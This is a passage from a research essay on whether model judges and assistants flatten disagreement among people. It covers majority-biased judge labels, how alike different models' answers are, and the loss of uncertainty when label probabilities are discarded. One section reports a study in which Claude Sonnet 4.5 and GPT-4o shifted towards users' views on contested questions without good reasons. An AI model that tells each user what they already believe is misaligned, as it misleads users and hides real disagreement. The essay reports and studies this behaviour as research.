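Agreement rates can't show whether a model judge represents minorities, though they are often used to defend model judges. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) cites a study by Zheng and colleagues that found GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another, and another by Lee and colleagues in which training on model feedback worked about as well as training on human feedback for summaries and dialogue. These are good reasons to use model judges for such tasks. But on our post, two randomly chosen people would agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while a judge that always sided with the majority would agree with a random person 60% of the time. That judge would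 score higher than a human rater despite ignoring the minority.

Using a model as the judge could have a large effect on training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how training on model feedback replaces the probability that humans prefer an answer with the probability that the judge does. Suppose a judge chose "hateful" for our post 99% of the time. With an inverse temperature of 1 and an evenly divided reference model, the trained model would then answer "hateful" 99% of the time, rather than the 60% that human votes would produce. The judge would have removed most of the minority's influence before the language model's training began.

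*Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) provides some direct evidence that a judge's leanings can spread in this way. Biased judges passed behavioural traits to a neutral model through preference labels alone. In the main experiment, the judge could see the probabilities of the answers, which an ordinary judge may not be able to see.

Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), relabelling 2,400 legal answers with three other models left the preference unchanged in 91.7% of pairs and reversed it in 1.2%. The judges could agree this closely because the original labels were right, or because they all favour the majority's answer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out that when a panel of judges decides which examples to keep, the resulting data depend on how far the judges' errors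 overlap.

None of these experiments tracked a known disagreement among people from a judge's labels through to the trained model's answers. The harm to people with minority views is therefore inferred from the findings that judges are too decisive on divided questions and that training can pass on a judge's preferences.

### The same answer from many assistants

When many people consult assistants, variety between them could partly make up for a lack of variety within each. Suppose three assistants each had an independent 60% chance of calling our post hateful. Someone who asked all three would have a 72% chance of hearing both verdicts. If all three always gave the majority's verdict, that person would hear only that verdict.

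*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) measured how alike models' answers are by giving 105 models from more than 20 developers 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." The design called for eight answers to each prompt from every model. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers about trees. In 28 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of the total. When the prompt was just to pick a word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

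People's answers also cluster, so Parikh compared the models' answers in 20 categories with older records of the first examples American students had listed. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the categories. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. Orange was the first fruit named by 14% of the students but appeared in only 3 of 828 model answers. This is the same kind of loss as when a minority label disappears, although here it harms nobody.

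The comparison isn't exact, because the students listed as many examples as they could and the models gave only one. There were also exceptions. When asked for a country, 66% of the students named the United States, while the models spread their answers over several countries and almost never chose it.

The census also gives some evidence about the cause. In three open model families, SFT moved answers further towards those most models give than any other training stage did. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3.1, the share of answers matching the most common one rose from 23% to 54% with SFT and to 57% by the end of reinforcement learning. The base model already ranked that answer first among the likely candidates in 68% of categories, so SFT mostly strengthened an existing tendency. Reasoning also made answers more conventional in 22 of the 25 models where users could turn it off.

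*Artificial Hivemind* also found sameness in longer answers. Jiang and colleagues gave each model 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each, and measured how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale with a maximum of 1. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Between different models' answers, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models wrote an identical motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

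Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, 2026) showed that these figures exaggerate the problem. Jiang and colleagues had used answers to unrelated requests as their baseline, and the similarity between those was only about 0.11. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief", and found that between 20% and 32% of these pairs also scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61% of all pairs scored above 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to increase variety, so some sameness remains after the correction.

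They also found that asking for original or unexpected metaphors made the answers more varied by several measures, although the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly. Neither study compared the models' answers with people's. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

Results about trees and metaphors are weak evidence about disputed judgements, because omitting orange misrepresents nobody and models may differ more on questions of value. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that the best answers from eight models, combined, covered far more viewpoints than any one model's answers, which suggests that models do differ more on such questions. The census is a good reason not to treat three assistants as three independent opinions, but it doesn't show that they would all take the majority's side on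 our post.

### Whether users need the distribution

There is a strong case that most users lose little. Someone who wants a fact or a working program needs the best answer, not a sample of what people believe. If 60% of people consider a post hateful, an assistant that varied its answers to match public opinion would tell 60 users out of 100 that the post is hateful and the other 40 that it isn't. Each person's answer would depend on chance, and nobody would learn that opinion is divided. Anyone who wants to know the split can ask for it, and the best post-trained models can estimate it fairly well.

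Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, also start from the fact that each user sees one answer and not a distribution. They are most concerned about assistants that agree with whoever is asking. If an assistant tells the 60 people who find our post hateful that it is, and tells the other 40 that it isn't, its answers match public opinion perfectly, but it has only confirmed each user's own view.

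The researchers argue that an assistant should instead acknowledge the limits of a view, point out reasonable disagreement, and change its position only for good reasons. In their small test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o tended to move towards the user's view on contested questions and rarely gave good reasons for doing so. The result depends on the researchers' standard for what counts as a good reason, which they accept is disputable.

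Their argument suggests that emulation matters little in ordinary conversation, though it remains essential for simulating survey respondents. It also makes Overton pluralism more important, because users who don't know that a question is disputed won't ask how opinion divides. Someone who asks whether a joke is hateful and gets a confident "yes" has no obvious reason to ask how many people would disagree. Some models do give a warning, such as those that answered "hard to say" to divisive questions in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, but that study's prompt offered the option. These studies measured the models' answers, not what users went on to believe or do, so the harm to users is again inferred.

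### Labels passed on without their uncertainty

The clearest demonstrated harm occurs when researchers use a model's labels in further analysis. Suppose a model gives one post a 95% probability of being hateful and another 55%. If the dataset keeps only the most likely label, both posts are labelled "hateful", and people who use the dataset later can't tell that the model was much less certain about the second.

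*Beyond Hard Labels* (Wang and Li, 2026) measured the effect of discarding these probabilities. GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3 estimated the probability of each label for news sentences, online comments and reports of protests. In all six comparisons on the two datasets with several human votes per item, the full probabilities were closer to the votes than single labels were. On hate speech, for example, Claude Sonnet 5's average Jensen-Shannon divergence from the votes was 0.178 with probabilities and 0.232 with single labels.

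They then used the labels to estimate differences between sources, such as how much more hate speech there was on Twitter than on Reddit, and corrected the models' errors with a small sample of human labels. Keeping the probabilities reduced the error in these estimates by 3% to 21% with the simpler of two correction methods, and by 0.6% to 4% with the other, which already learned from the human labels. It helped in all nine combinations of model and dataset under both methods, but in only five without any human correction, so a model's probabilities are not a substitute for human judgements.

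For hate speech and news, the study used the label most annotators chose as its reference answer. Discarding a model's uncertainty therefore made the estimates worse even for researchers who only wanted to know the majority view.
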